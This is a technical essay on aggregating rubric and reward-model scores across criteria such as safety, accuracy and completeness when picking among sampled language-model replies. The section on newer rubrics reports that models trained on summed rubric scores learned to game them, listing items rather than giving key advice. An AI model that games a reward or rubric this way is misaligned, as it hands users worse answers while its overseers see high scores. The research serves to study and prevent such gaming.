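Decision analysts have two standard ways of finding exchange rates. In swing weighting, people compare improvements across a stated range. Morton asks house buyers to imagine owning a house that is as bad as possible in every respect, and a fairy godmother who offers to fix one thing at a time. The buyers say what they would fix first, and then how much each of the other improvements is worth as a fraction of that one. If the improvement from $l_j$ to $h_j$ on criterion $j$ has value $V_j$, the weight per point is

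$$w_j = \frac{V_j}{h_j - l_j}$$

The anchors for the mould replies were 2 to 7 for safety and 0 to 10 for accuracy and completeness. If a developer values moving from the bottom to the top of each range equally, a point of safety should get twice the weight of a point on the other criteria, because the safety range spans five points instead of ten. These weights select C, as the anchored scores did. Equal weights on the raw scores would select A, although the developer could describe either weighting as treating the criteria as equally important.

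Trade-off weighting asks people to make two responses equally good. Imagine two replies with the same accuracy. One scores 9 for completeness and 3 for safety. The other scores only 5 for completeness, and the developer asks what safety score $x$ would make up for this. The answer gives the exchange rate:

$$\frac{w_{\text{safety}}}{w_{\text{completeness}}} = \frac{4}{x-3}$$

If people say 5, a point of safety is worth two points of completeness. C wins if their answer is below 6.2, as long as a point of accuracy counts as much as a point of completeness.

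People answer such questions imperfectly. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments on whether weights change when the range of outcomes changes, as they should. Weights based on direct ratings of importance didn't change with the range. Swing and trade-off weights did, but less than they should have. Trade-off questions also gave more weight to the most important attribute than the other methods did. Evaluators should therefore ask both swing and trade-off questions and discuss any large disagreement. Morton suggests that experts could do the scoring and representatives of the people affected could set the weights. A chemist may know how dangerous the fumes are, but that doesn't settle how much completeness a user should give up to avoid them.

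Applying a single weight to a criterion also treats every point as equally valuable. If moving from 2 to 4 on safety matters more than moving from 8 to 10, the developer should convert the scores before weighting them. In Morton's bisection method, people name the score that divides the scale into two equally valuable improvements. If that score is 4, going from 0 to 4 is worth as much as going from 4 to 10, and a 4 becomes 50 on a new scale from 0 to 100. People then divide each of these two ranges in the same way to convert the remaining scores.

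### When adding is legitimate

Adding scores assumes preferential independence, meaning that the trade-off between two criteria doesn't depend on the level of a third. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that when this holds, a sum of suitably converted scores represents the preferences, provided that at least three criteria matter, the preferences are complete and consistent, and small changes in scores never cause jumps in preference. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made preferential independence a standard part of decision analysis in their 1976 textbook.

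With only two criteria, there is no third criterion to check, so the theorem requires a different condition. Suppose some gain in safety exactly offsets either a drop in completeness from 9 to 7 or a drop from 5 to 4. Then any other gain in safety, from any starting level, that exactly offsets one of those drops must also exactly offset the other.

The mould replies probably violate preferential independence. If a treatment is safe, the user would accept slightly less precise instructions in exchange for the missing steps. If the treatment is dangerous, the lack of those steps may stop the user from carrying it out, so adding them could make the reply worse. How much accuracy is worth giving up for completeness therefore depends on safety. A sum gives reply A full credit for its thorough instructions, even though following them would fill the bathroom with fumes.

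Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for MCDA*, warn that overlooking such interactions is a serious mistake. One sign of an interaction is that an expert answers a question about one criterion with "it depends" and names another. Sometimes merging the two criteria solves the problem. In Morton's example, a house buyer wants a park or a swimming pool nearby but doesn't need both, so the buyer should score "facilities for exercise" instead. For the mould replies, a developer could replace accuracy and completeness with the share of the necessary steps that a reply describes correctly.

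In other cases the developer needs a rule that doesn't simply add the scores. Health economists multiply years of life by quality of life, because zero extra years have no value at any quality. For rubrics used in training, *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) links the criteria in a graph and adjusts each criterion's score according to the criteria it depends on before combining the scores.

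### Counting the same thing twice

A developer can double a criterion's weight by accident. If a rubric has one criterion for whether a reply is safe to follow and another for whether it avoids harmful fumes, each of the mould replies could get the same score on both. The four scores for each reply then add up to 24, 24 and 27, as if safety had a weight of two, and C replaces A as the winner.

In a long rubric, it is easy to miss that several minor criteria can together outweigh a major one. In Promptfoo, a weight applies to every check of a given type. A developer who considers correctness three times as important as quality might give one correctness test a weight of 3 and each of four quality questions a weight of 1. Code that fails the test but satisfies all four questions then scores 4 out of 7, while code that passes the test but fails all four questions scores 3.

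Correlation alone is a poor reason to delete a criterion. Accurate replies may also tend to be safe, but a developer would still want to notice an accurate reply that is unsafe. The UK guide recommends removing correlated criteria only when performance on one clearly causes performance on the other. An alternative to deleting criteria is to fix a total weight for safety and divide it among the rubric's safety questions.

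*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats the verdicts on a rubric as evidence about one underlying quality instead of assigning points, much as exam boards estimate ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. This suits ten questions about completeness better than a mixture of questions about accuracy and safety, which are different qualities. It may still double count, because standard models of this kind assume that errors on different questions are independent, which is false for two versions of the same question.

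### How much the choice depends on the weights

Let safety have weight $w$, and let accuracy and completeness share the rest equally. The weighted averages for the mould replies are $9-6w$ for A, 6 for B and $6.5+0.5w$ for C:

| Weight on safety | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 6.00 | 6.50 | A |
| 0.20 | 7.80 | 6.00 | 6.60 | A |
| 0.33 | 7.00 | 6.00 | 6.67 | A |
| 0.50 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.75 | C |
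| 1 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 7.00 | C |

C overtakes A when the weight on safety reaches about 0.385, not far above the equal weight of 0.333. The split between accuracy and completeness also matters. If safety keeps a third of the weight and the developer moves some from completeness to accuracy, C takes the lead once the weight on completeness falls below about 0.22.

The UK guide recommends testing whether changes in the weights would change the winner before accepting a result. In its example, raising one criterion's weight from 50% to 60% and lowering two others swaps the top two options. When such a small change switches the winner, the scores alone don't support a firm choice. But if one colleague wants a safety weight of 0.45 and another wants 0.6, C wins either way, so they don't need to agree on the weight. A developer can run the same test on stored score tables from many prompts and count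 how often a plausible change in weights changes which response the user receives.

### Responses that no weights select

B is not dominated, but it never appears in the table's last column. The earlier mixture of A and C shows that no non-negative weights can make B the sole winner. At best, B is in a three-way tie, which happens when accuracy has no weight and the other two criteria have equal weights.

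More generally, a response can be the sole winner under some set of non-negative weights exactly when no average of the other responses' scores, however weighted, matches or beats it on every criterion. A developer can check this with a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that takes negligible time to solve for a table of this size.

B may still be a good choice, because each user receives one response, not a mixture. Giving A to a quarter of users and C to the rest would match B's safety score on average, but a quarter of users would still get the fumes. If a developer thinks B is the best of the three, adjusting the weights won't help, and the developer has to change the rule itself.

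### Minimum scores

One such change is to reject any response that scores below a minimum on some criterion, then rank the rest by weighted sum. Requiring a safety score of at least 5 eliminates A, and C wins with a sum of 20 to B's 18. If the minimum is 6 on every criterion, only B remains.

Weighted sums let strengths on some criteria make up for a failure on another. When decision makers refuse to accept this, Morton recommends removing the unacceptable options. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* also suggests absolute minimums as a partial remedy.

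The minimum has to apply to the individual criterion. Promptfoo instead offers a threshold on the weighted average. On a scale from 0 to 1, the weighted averages of mould replies A, B and C are 0.70, 0.60 and 0.67, so a threshold of 0.7 would reject B and C and return A, the reply whose advice would produce dangerous fumes.

Setting a minimum safety score doesn't require deciding how much extra accuracy would make up for a loss of safety, but a score of 5 must mean the same thing on every prompt and after every change of judge. The judge update described earlier lowered B's safety score to 4.7, so B would fail a minimum of 5.

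Random errors matter most near the threshold, where a tenth of a point can decide whether a response passes. Suppose the judge's errors on safety are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, and that the table shows the true scores. B, with a true score of 6, would fail the minimum of 5 about 16% of the time, and A, with a true score of 3, would pass 2.3% of the time. But if the model produced sixteen replies as dangerous as A, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 31%.

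Averaging four independent scorings halves the random error, which cuts B's risk of failing to 2.3% and almost eliminates A's chance of passing. The developer can save money by rescoring only the responses close to the threshold and the one they are about to select.

### Strict priority

Another option is to rank the criteria and use each one only to break ties on those above it. With safety first, C wins, and safety becomes a dictator in Arrow's sense. For whole-number scores from 0 to 10, a weighted sum with weights of 121, 11 and 1 gives the same order, so a one-point lead on safety outweighs 10-point leads on both other criteria.

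Treating scores within one point of each other as tied can produce cycles. Suppose safety takes strict priority over accuracy, and three replies score 5, 6 and 7 for safety and 9, 8 and 7 for accuracy. The first beats the second on accuracy because their safety scores count as tied, and the second beats the third for the same reason. But the third beats the first on safety, because those scores are two points apart. Grouping the safety scores into fixed bands, such as "unsafe", "acceptable" and "safe", avoids the cycle. Strict priority then works much like a series of minimum scores, with the same jumps at the edges of the bands.

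### When no response passes

Any minimum score can eliminate every response. Promptfoo returns nothing if no output reaches the threshold, and without a threshold it returns what its documentation calls the "least bad" output. Developers should decide in advance whether to sample again, refuse or lower the minimum when no response passes.

Drawing again works well only if good responses are reasonably common. If each response passes with probability $p$, the developer needs $1/p$ draws on average, or five when $p$ is 0.2. Suppose the judge makes the same errors as before, and only 1% of replies are as safe as C while the rest are as dangerous as A. Drawing until one passes would then return a dangerous reply about 70% of the time, because dangerous replies so outnumber safe ones that most of those that pass do so by mistake. The developer should therefore limit the number of attempts.

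After that, what to do depends on the criterion. Relaxing a minimum for completeness may be harmless, and an incomplete answer that tells the user some steps are missing is better than no answer. Relaxing a minimum for safety defeats its purpose, so it is usually better to refuse or give a prepared reply ("open the window and use a shop-bought mould remover as directed").

### A soft rule for being good on everything

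Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a rule that penalises weak points without a sharp cut-off. They count a response as good on a criterion if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. If $r_i(x,y)$ is the Bradley-Terry reward of response $y$ on criterion $i$, and $r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reward of the reference, the probability of this is

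$$P(G_i = 1 \mid x,y) = \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $G_i = 1$ means "good on criterion $i$".

The derivation starts from training. Let $\pi_0$ be the original model, and let $G = 1$ mean that a response is good. Wang and colleagues want a new model that produces each response with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\, P(G = 1 \mid x,y)^{1/\gamma}$$

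When $\gamma = 1$, these are the responses the original model would give if it kept only good ones. A smaller $\gamma$ favours good responses more strongly. The usual training method maximises a utility $u(x,y)$ minus $\gamma$ times a penalty for moving away from the original model, and its ideal result is a model with probabilities proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{u(x,y)/\gamma}$$

The two expressions match if $u(x,y) = \log P(G = 1 \mid x,y)$.

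With several criteria, a response must be good on all of them. Separate reward models give only the probability for each criterion, which doesn't determine the probability of succeeding on all of them together. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgments on different criteria are independent. The probabilities then multiply, and their logarithms add:

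$$u(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

In best-of-n, choosing the response with the highest $u$ means choosing the one most likely to be good on every criterion. The rule is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities that the response is good on each criterion. Because probabilities have a true zero, the arbitrary zeros of the raw rewards are not a problem.

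In their example, two responses are scored on two criteria. The first has a 0.9 chance of beating the reference on each criterion, and the second has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. The raw rewards, measured from the references, are about 2.2 and 2.2 for the first response and −0.2 and 4.6 for the second. Both pairs add up to 4.4, so a plain sum ranks the responses equally. The transformed rule favours the first response by about 1.8 to 1, because its chance of beating the reference on both criteria is 0.81, compared with about 0.45 for the second.

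Far below the reference, $\log \sigma(z)$ is almost equal to $z$, so each extra point of reward counts nearly in full, but far above the reference it flattens out near zero and further gains hardly count. For example, with $\gamma = 1$, raising a response's chance of beating the reference from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies its relative probability by about 10 if the model trains on the raw reward, but by only 1.01 if it trains on the transformed reward.

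The transformation is monotone, so it keeps the order of the rewards. This means that, like calibration, it can't change which response best-of-n picks on a single reward, provided the reference is the same for every response to the prompt. When the developer adds several transformed rewards together, the winner can change, because the transformation changes the gaps between the responses' scores on each reward.

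Changing the reference can change which mould reply wins. Suppose we treat the judge's scores as if they were Bradley-Terry rewards. With a reference of 5 on each criterion, the chances of being good on everything are 11% for A, 39% for B and 42% for C, so C wins. With a reference of 3, they are 50%, 86.4% and 85.9%, so B wins narrowly, although it could not win under any weighted sum. A lower reference lets a criterion reach its ceiling sooner, which gives the other criteria more influence. Wang and colleagues therefore use the references in place of weights.

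The independence assumption can also determine which response wins. Suppose one overall impression drives all the judgments, so that anyone who approves of a response on its weakest criterion also approves of it on the others. The chance of being good on everything then equals the lowest of the three chances. With a reference of 5, this is 12% for A, 73% for B and 50% for C, so B beats C. In the paper's example, however, the first response wins no matter how the judgments depend on each other, because its chance of being good on everything is at least 80% and the second's is at most 45%.

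Wang and colleagues tested the rule with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, drawing up to 191 responses per prompt from a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They compared it with an equally weighted sum of the raw rewards, the best of nine weightings tried. They used estimates of the original model's median reward on each criterion as references. A response counted as a success if a larger reward model scored it above the median of the original model's responses on both criteria.

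The transformed rule succeeded significantly more often and selected responses with more balanced rewards. Because best-of-n stays fairly close to the original model's behaviour, Wang and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to requiring responses to be good on both criteria, not to exploiting errors in the reward models less. The measure of success somewhat favours their rule because it also requires a response to be good on both criteria. The larger reward model learned from the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it could share some of their mistakes. The experiment supports the rule for developers who want every criterion to reach an acceptable level, but it doesn't show that users prefer the selected responses overall.

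### Vetoes and grouped criteria in newer rubrics

Much of the recent work on combining criteria concerns rewards for training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two basic approaches: a weighted sum of separate yes-or-no verdicts, and a single score from a judge that reads the whole rubric. Several later methods add a veto to the sum. *CARE* sets the rubric score to 0 if a response breaks any constraint against gaming the reward. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed "pitfall" cancels the credit for both the answer and the rubric.

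*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if a response scores below 0.5 on one essential criterion or below 1 on two. These thresholds can have odd effects when scores are fine-grained. A response with essential scores of 0.99 and 0.99 would get zero, while one with 0.5 and 1 would keep its full weighted sum.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which covers medical advice among other subjects, provides the most detailed evidence against the plain sum. Before any training, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how a weighted sum of rubric verdicts changed. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A best-of-n rule using this sum could therefore select an answer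 that mentions more items over one that includes the key recommendation, such as calling an ambulance.

As these edits suggest, training on the sum raised the model's score on the rubric criteria from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on criteria written by physicians and kept out of training from 54.1 to 26.0. Changing the weights didn't improve the score on the physicians' criteria, which was 25.3. Grouping the same rubric criteria and giving credit only when a whole group was satisfied raised it to 34.9. The full method, which rewrites each group as one description and adds a condition that cancels the group's credit, raised it to 36.8.

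All these results are still well below the untrained model's 54.1. An LLM judge rather than a physician applied the criteria. Training also gives a model many chances to learn what a rule rewards too heavily, so selecting among an unchanged model's responses may do less damage.

All-or-nothing credit doesn't seem essential. A version with four levels of credit per group scored 36.3, and asking the judge for one score on the whole checklist gave 36.7, though a single score doesn't show how the judge traded the criteria off against each other. When scores are noisy, graded credit for a group of related criteria is probably safer, because a response then loses only part of the group's credit if one verdict is wrong.

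## Keeping the choice stable when responses are added or removed

The set of responses being compared can change if the developer draws a few more samples, loses one to a time limit, or splits a large sample across several servers. These changes don't affect the quality of the responses already drawn, so they shouldn't affect which of those responses ranks higher. A rule that computes each response's combined score from its own scores alone keeps that order fixed. The order can change under two common rules, the Borda count and adding scores after normalising them over the sample.

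### Conditions for a stable choice

Let $W(S)$ be the set of winners that a rule picks from a set of responses $S$. It usually contains one response, but it can contain several that tie. Economists use these conditions to describe consistent choice from changing sets:

- Contraction: a winner still wins after the developer removes other responses.
- Expansion: a response that wins in two sets also wins in their union.
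- Path independence: choosing within batches and then among the batch winners gives the same result as choosing from all the responses at once.

In symbols, path independence requires that for any sets $S$ and $T$,

$$W(S \cup T) = W\big(W(S) \cup W(T)\big)$$

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow argued in 1963 that collective rankings should be transitive so that the final choice doesn't depend on the path taken to it, but he didn't develop the idea. The economist Charles Plott turned the idea into a precise condition in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice* (1973) and studied which rules satisfy it.

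### Why a fixed combined score meets them

Suppose each response $y$ has a combined score $u(y)$ that depends only on its own scores, and $W(S)$ contains the responses in $S$ with the highest $u$. A response with the highest $u$ in a set also has the highest $u$ in any subset that contains it, so contraction holds. A response with the highest $u$ in both $S$ and $T$ also has the highest $u$ in their union, so expansion holds.

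To show path independence, let $m$ be the highest score in $S \cup T$. Every response that scores $m$ wins its own batch and reaches the final round, where nothing scores higher. The final round therefore returns exactly the responses that score $m$, which are also the winners from the full set.

A developer who needs a single response also has to break ties in a way that doesn't depend on the batches. Keeping the earliest response drawn works, but picking at random lets the batches affect each response's chance of being chosen. If three responses tie and the software picks from all of them at once, each has a one-in-three chance. If it picks between the first two and then between that winner and the third, the third has a one-in-two chance.

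Fixed minimum scores also pass, because the developer can rank every response that reaches the minimum above every response that doesn't. A cut-off that depends on the other responses in the sample fails. Suppose a rule discards the least safe response and returns the one with the highest sum among the rest. Given the three mould replies, it discards A and returns C. If the model then produces a useless and even more dangerous reply with scores of 0, 0 and 2, the rule discards that reply instead and returns A, despite the danger from fumes.

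### What the conditions imply about the rule

If a rule always returns exactly one response, contraction alone means it acts as if it were picking the response with the highest combined score. Say that one response beats another if the rule picks it when those two are the only candidates. By contraction, the winner from a larger set beats every other response in that set. Three responses can't beat each other in a cycle, because each would lose to one of the others, so none could be the winner from the three. The responses therefore have a strict order, and the rule always returns the highest one available. Giving higher numbers to responses higher in that order produces a combined score.

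To keep the choice of one response stable, a developer must in effect give each response a fixed score. Several ways of computing that score qualify, including the sum, the product and leximin.

Rules that return a shortlist are less restricted. For example, returning every response that isn't dominated meets all three conditions, although it doesn't rank A, B and C. Path independence requires "better than" to be transitive but doesn't require this of "as good as" (Stanford Encyclopedia).

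Shortlisting the best response on each criterion is also path-independent, but it fails expansion. B is shortlisted when compared with A alone because it is safer, and with C alone because it is more complete. When all three are compared, A is best on accuracy and completeness and C is best on safety, so B is dropped. This may not matter if a person makes the final choice, but that person would never see B, the most balanced response.

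### How normalisation over the sample changes the winner

Normalisation over the sample usually applies the formula for fixed anchors, but with the lowest and highest scores in the sample as the anchors, so they become 0 and 1 on each criterion. The developer then adds the rescaled scores. Suppose the model produces another mould reply, E, which scores 0 for accuracy, 0 for completeness and 5 for safety. B and C both dominate it, so it has no chance of winning, but it changes the totals:

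| Response | Total among A, B and C | Total after adding E |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| B | 1.00 | 2.08 |
| C | 1.67 | 2.44 |
| E | – | 0.50 |

A wins without E and C wins with it, although the judge's scores for A and C haven't changed. Adding E widens the accuracy range from 3 points to 9 and the completeness range from 4 to 9. A point of accuracy is then worth 1/9 instead of 1/3, and a point of completeness 1/9 instead of 1/4, while a point of safety is still worth 1/4. Each criterion's range therefore acts as an implicit weight, which one bad response can change.

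This example breaks all three conditions. C wins among the four replies but loses once the developer removes E. A wins against B and C, and also against E alone, but not against all three together. Choosing among A, B and C, then between that winner and E, gives A, while choosing from all four at once gives C. Dividing by the standard deviation instead of the range doesn't fix this, because A still wins without E and C still wins with it.

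Normalisation also magnifies small differences, as with the family choosing among equally safe cars. Suppose the developer adds a tone criterion and averages several scorings, which gives A, B and C scores of 7.0, 7.0 and 7.2. The 0.2 difference is probably noise, but normalisation turns it into a full point for C, which then beats A 2.67 to 2.00. If all three had scored 7.0, the formula would divide by zero, so the developer would have to leave tone out, and A would win again.

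### The Borda count and near-duplicates

The Borda count ignores the sizes of the scores, but it also depends on which other responses are in the sample. If last place on a criterion earns 0 points and each place above it earns one more, a response's total is the number of times it beats another response, counted over all criteria. Suppose the model also produces F, which scores 1, 1 and 4. The totals for the original replies are:

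| Responses in the sample | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 2 | 3 | A |
| A, B, C, E | 6 | 5 | 6 | A and C tie |
| A, B, C, E, F | 8 | 8 | 9 | C |
| A, B, C and two slightly worse copies of C | 8 | 4 | 9 | C |
| A, B, C and two copies of C with identical scores | 8 | 4 | 6 | A |

Adding E gives C three points, because C beats E on all three criteria, but gives A only two, because A beats E only on accuracy and completeness. The same is true of F and of each slightly worse copy of C. Each such response therefore moves C one point closer to A, and adding a second one puts C ahead. For the same reason, Llama-2 reversed the order of two better models in the benchmark study described earlier.

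The copies are the more worrying case because samples from one model are often near-duplicates, especially at a low temperature. Two extra versions of C might differ by a few words and score a tenth of a point lower on each criterion. They give the user no better option than C, but adding them makes C win the Borda count.

If the judge gives the copies exactly the same scores as C, and tied responses share their points equally, copying C hurts it instead of helping. Each copy gives C half a point per criterion, or 1.5 points in total, while A still gains two. Whether copying helps or hurts C therefore depends on tiny differences in scoring that have nothing to do with whether A or C is better.

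A developer could remove near-duplicates before counting, but would then need to decide how similar two responses must be to count as near-duplicates. For example, two responses might recommend the same treatment in different words but give different safety warnings. Normalising scores by their range is much less sensitive to near-duplicates, because the scores they add fall inside the existing range or only just outside it.

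### The case for normalising

Normalisation lets a developer combine criteria that have no common unit. If a safety reward model's scores run from −2 to 1 and an accuracy model's from 40 to 90, accuracy will almost always decide which response has the highest raw total. Normalised totals stay the same however the developer shifts or stretches either model's scores. By Sen's theorem, they therefore can't satisfy independence, so adding or removing one response can change how two others rank.

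Economists have defended the corresponding rule for combining people's preferences, called relative utilitarianism. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) rescale each person's utilities so that the worst option has a utility of 0 and the best has 1, and then add them. They prove that this is the only rule that meets a weakened set of Arrow's conditions, changed mainly to let strength of preference count. Their abstract opens with a quoted argument that we can tell how strongly somebody prefers one option to another only by seeing how both compare with further options.

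An example in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) shows why someone might want to weaken Arrow's condition. One person gives three options utilities of 1, 0 and 0, and another gives them 1/3, 1 and 0. The first option has a higher total utility than the second, 4/3 to 1. If the first person's utility for the second option were 1/2, the second option would win by 3/2 to 4/3, even though both people would still rank these two options in the same order.

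That reversal is easy to accept, because the first person would now lose less if the second option won. Adding raw scores can produce the same kind of reversal. The reversal that E causes is harder to defend, because the sizes of A's and C's scores, not just their order, are unchanged.

Defenders of relative utilitarianism limit how far other options can affect the result. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) treats an option as irrelevant if everyone agrees that it is equivalent to a lottery over the other options. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) applies a similar condition to decisions under uncertainty. In a score table, a response halfway between A and B on every criterion would be irrelevant in this sense. Adding it does not change the normalised totals, because its scores lie inside the existing ranges. But no mixture of A, B and C has an accuracy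 of 0, so E counts as relevant, and the condition permits the reversal it causes.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, acknowledge that normalising rests on a value judgment. They measure strength of preference using gambles. If someone finds an option as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of their best option and a 30% chance of their worst, its utility for them is 0.7. They then assume that if two people have opposite, equally strong preferences between two options and everyone else is indifferent, the options are equally good for society. This treats people as having the same capacity for well-being even if they don't.

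For the three original mould replies, the same principle makes A's lead on completeness cancel C's lead on safety, because each lead spans the full range in the sample. A then wins because it leads on accuracy. The moral case for treating people equally doesn't apply to criteria, and a developer might reasonably think that the gap between the safest and the most dangerous reply matters more than the gap between the most and the least complete.

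The theory also takes the best and worst options from a fixed list, not from a few random draws. A developer who accepts the argument should therefore normalise by the best and worst responses that could plausibly occur. This favours fixed anchors, which keep the choice stable, over normalising across the sample.

### Whether the other responses carry information

Another argument for using the other responses is that their scores may give the developer information about the question or the judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an objection by the political scientist Gerry Mackie to Arrow's independence condition, and illustrates it with the 2000 US presidential election. Under the condition, the ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush must not depend on what voters thought of Ralph Nader. Voters' views of Abraham Lincoln are clearly irrelevant to that ranking, but their views of Nader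 may be relevant because he was on the ballot. Similarly, if every sampled response gets a low completeness score, the question may be hard, or the judge may be harsh on questions of that kind.

This information matters little when choosing the response with the highest sum. If a hard question lowers every completeness score equally, the same response still has the highest sum, as it would with a uniformly harsher judge. Difficulty matters more when responses must meet a fixed minimum, because good responses to a hard question might all fail.

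The other responses are most useful when the scale of the scores varies from prompt to prompt, because they can help show how much a one-point difference means on this prompt. In the document-ranking work described earlier, the scale varied about threefold across search queries.

However, the range is a poor way to use that information. An estimate of scale should stabilize as the sample grows, but the range depends only on the two most extreme scores and can only widen. Suppose most replies score 6 or 7 for safety, but one in twenty scores 0. The chance of drawing at least one 0 is 14% with three samples and 56% with sixteen. A 0 typically widens the safety range from one point to seven, so each point of safety loses six-sevenths of its weight. A single dangerous reply would therefore make safety count for much less in choosing among the others.

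### Batches, knockouts and early stopping

With a fixed combined score, a developer can split 64 responses among eight servers, have each server return only its best-scoring response, and compare those eight scores to make the final choice.

With normalisation over the sample, the same four replies with the same scores can produce different winners depending on how the software batches them. If A and E are in one batch and B and C in the other, A and C reach the final and A wins. If A, B and E are in one batch and C is alone in the other, B wins the first batch by 2.33 to A's 2.00, and C then beats B in the final.

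In a knockout, the software compares responses two at a time and keeps the winner of each pair. Normalising over only two responses gives 1 to the better one on each criterion and 0 to the other, so each response's total is the number of criteria it wins. The Borda count gives the same totals, so both rules become majority voting by criteria, and the winner can depend on the order of the matches, as it did for X, Y and Z. Here A beats B, C and E one-on-one, so it wins any knockout among the four, even though normalising over all four together selects C.

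Early stopping means drawing responses one at a time and stopping once one seems good enough. With a fixed combined score, the developer can discard all but the best response so far and replace it only when a better one is drawn. With normalisation over the sample, A leads after the first three responses, but adding E puts C ahead, so the developer has to keep every response and recompute the totals after each draw.

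A fixed stopping threshold doesn't work with normalised totals either, because the best response on each criterion gets a 1 however poor the sample is. If the model had produced only E and F, F would get a total of 2.00, the same as A gets among the three original replies.

### Ways to keep the choice stable

*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), which proposes a measure of how inefficient a social outcome is, offers a partial fix. Because relative utilitarianism is sensitive to adding or deleting dominated options, the paper normalises only over those that aren't dominated. E would then have no effect on the ranges, and A would win with or without it. Removing dominated responses before a Borda count would likewise eliminate E, F and the slightly worse copies of C.

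Undominated responses can still change the result. A flat refusal might score 0 for accuracy, 0 for completeness and 8 for safety. No other response dominates it, because it is the safest. Adding it to A, B and C changes their normalised totals to 2.00, 1.93 and 2.24, so C wins. Refusals are common enough that a developer shouldn't rely on this repair alone.

A full fix has to set the scale without using the candidates, which fixed anchors do. With the anchors used earlier for the mould replies, E gets a total of 0.6 and the other totals stay the same, so C wins with or without E. Anchors take some work to define, but defining them requires the developer to state what the best and worst scores on each criterion mean.

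If nobody can define anchors, the developer can estimate the scale from earlier samples and then keep it fixed. Suppose stored responses to past prompts have standard deviations of 2 points for accuracy, 2 for completeness and 1 for safety. Dividing the mould scores by these values gives totals of 12 for A, 12 for B and 13.5 for C, and adding or removing other responses doesn't change them. Standard deviations or percentiles are better than the full range because one extreme response affects them less.

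A frozen scale may not suit every prompt, since a point can mean different things on different prompts. The developer could instead draw a separate set of responses to the same prompt, use it only to set the scale, and choose from the remaining responses. This requires more samples, and a different calibration set might lead to a different winner. But once the scale is set, adding or removing candidates can't reverse the order of two others.

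Reference responses can stabilize the Borda count in a similar way. The developer counts how often each candidate beats a fixed panel of references and ignores how the candidates rank against one another. The panel should include responses of varied quality. If it contains only E and F, which are both poor, B and C beat them on every criterion and tie on 6 points, while A gets 4. Wang and colleagues' reference rewards also keep the choice stable if the developer fixes them before drawing the candidates.

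Normalising over the sample may still be acceptable when the criteria have no known units, the developer always chooses from a single batch of fixed size, and a bad choice does little harm. Developers can check how unstable the choice is on their own data by deleting each losing response in turn from stored score tables and rerunning the rule. With responses A, B, C and E, deleting A or B leaves C as the winner, but deleting E makes A the winner.

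## How many responses to draw

If the scoring method stays the same, drawing more responses can raise the winner's combined score but never lower it. The score can be wrong, though, so the winner may not be any better, and each extra response costs money and takes time. The gain from a score that is never wrong is the most a developer can expect from a larger $n$.

### The gain with a perfect score

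Suppose one score measures quality exactly and never produces ties. The developer draws $n$ responses, keeps the best, and then draws one more. Each of the $n+1$ responses is equally likely to be the best of them all, so the extra one beats the winner with probability $1/(n+1)$. The winner therefore beats a fresh response with probability

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

This is also the winner's expected percentile among all the responses the model could give. The winner of four draws is at the 80th percentile on average, and the winner of sixteen is at the 94th. A seventeenth draw adds only a third of a percentage point.

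A percentile doesn't show how much better the winner is. If quality is normally distributed, the winner's expected lead over the average response keeps growing with $n$, but it stays below $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations (logarithms here are natural):

| Responses drawn | Expected percentile | Expected lead in standard deviations | Limit on divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.03 | 0.64 |
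| 16 | 94.1% | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 2.34 | 3.17 |
| 256 | 99.6% | 2.83 | 4.55 |

Going from 64 draws to 256 requires 192 more responses and raises the best score by about half a standard deviation. On a scale that stops at 10, the gains end sooner, because once a response scores 10, further draws can only tie it.

The last column concerns how far selection moves the output away from the model's original behaviour. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average logarithm of how many times likelier selection makes the response it returns. A response at percentile $u$ wins only if the other $n-1$ all score lower, so selection makes it $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. For the winner, the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$, which gives a divergence of

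$$\log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives the exact divergence if the model never repeats a response and scores never tie. Otherwise it gives an upper bound. For instance, if a model always writes the same reply, best-of-n changes nothing and the divergence is zero. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) treat the formula as exact in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* and use it to convert 405 draws into a divergence of 5.

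Divergence grows slowly with $n$, but it is an average, so it can hide rare failures. The derivation also shows that selection can make a response up to $n$ times as likely. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is dangerous but wrongly gets the judge's highest score. Best-of-16 returns such a reply about 0.16% of the time, and best-of-1,024 nearly 10% of the time.

### Meeting several requirements at once

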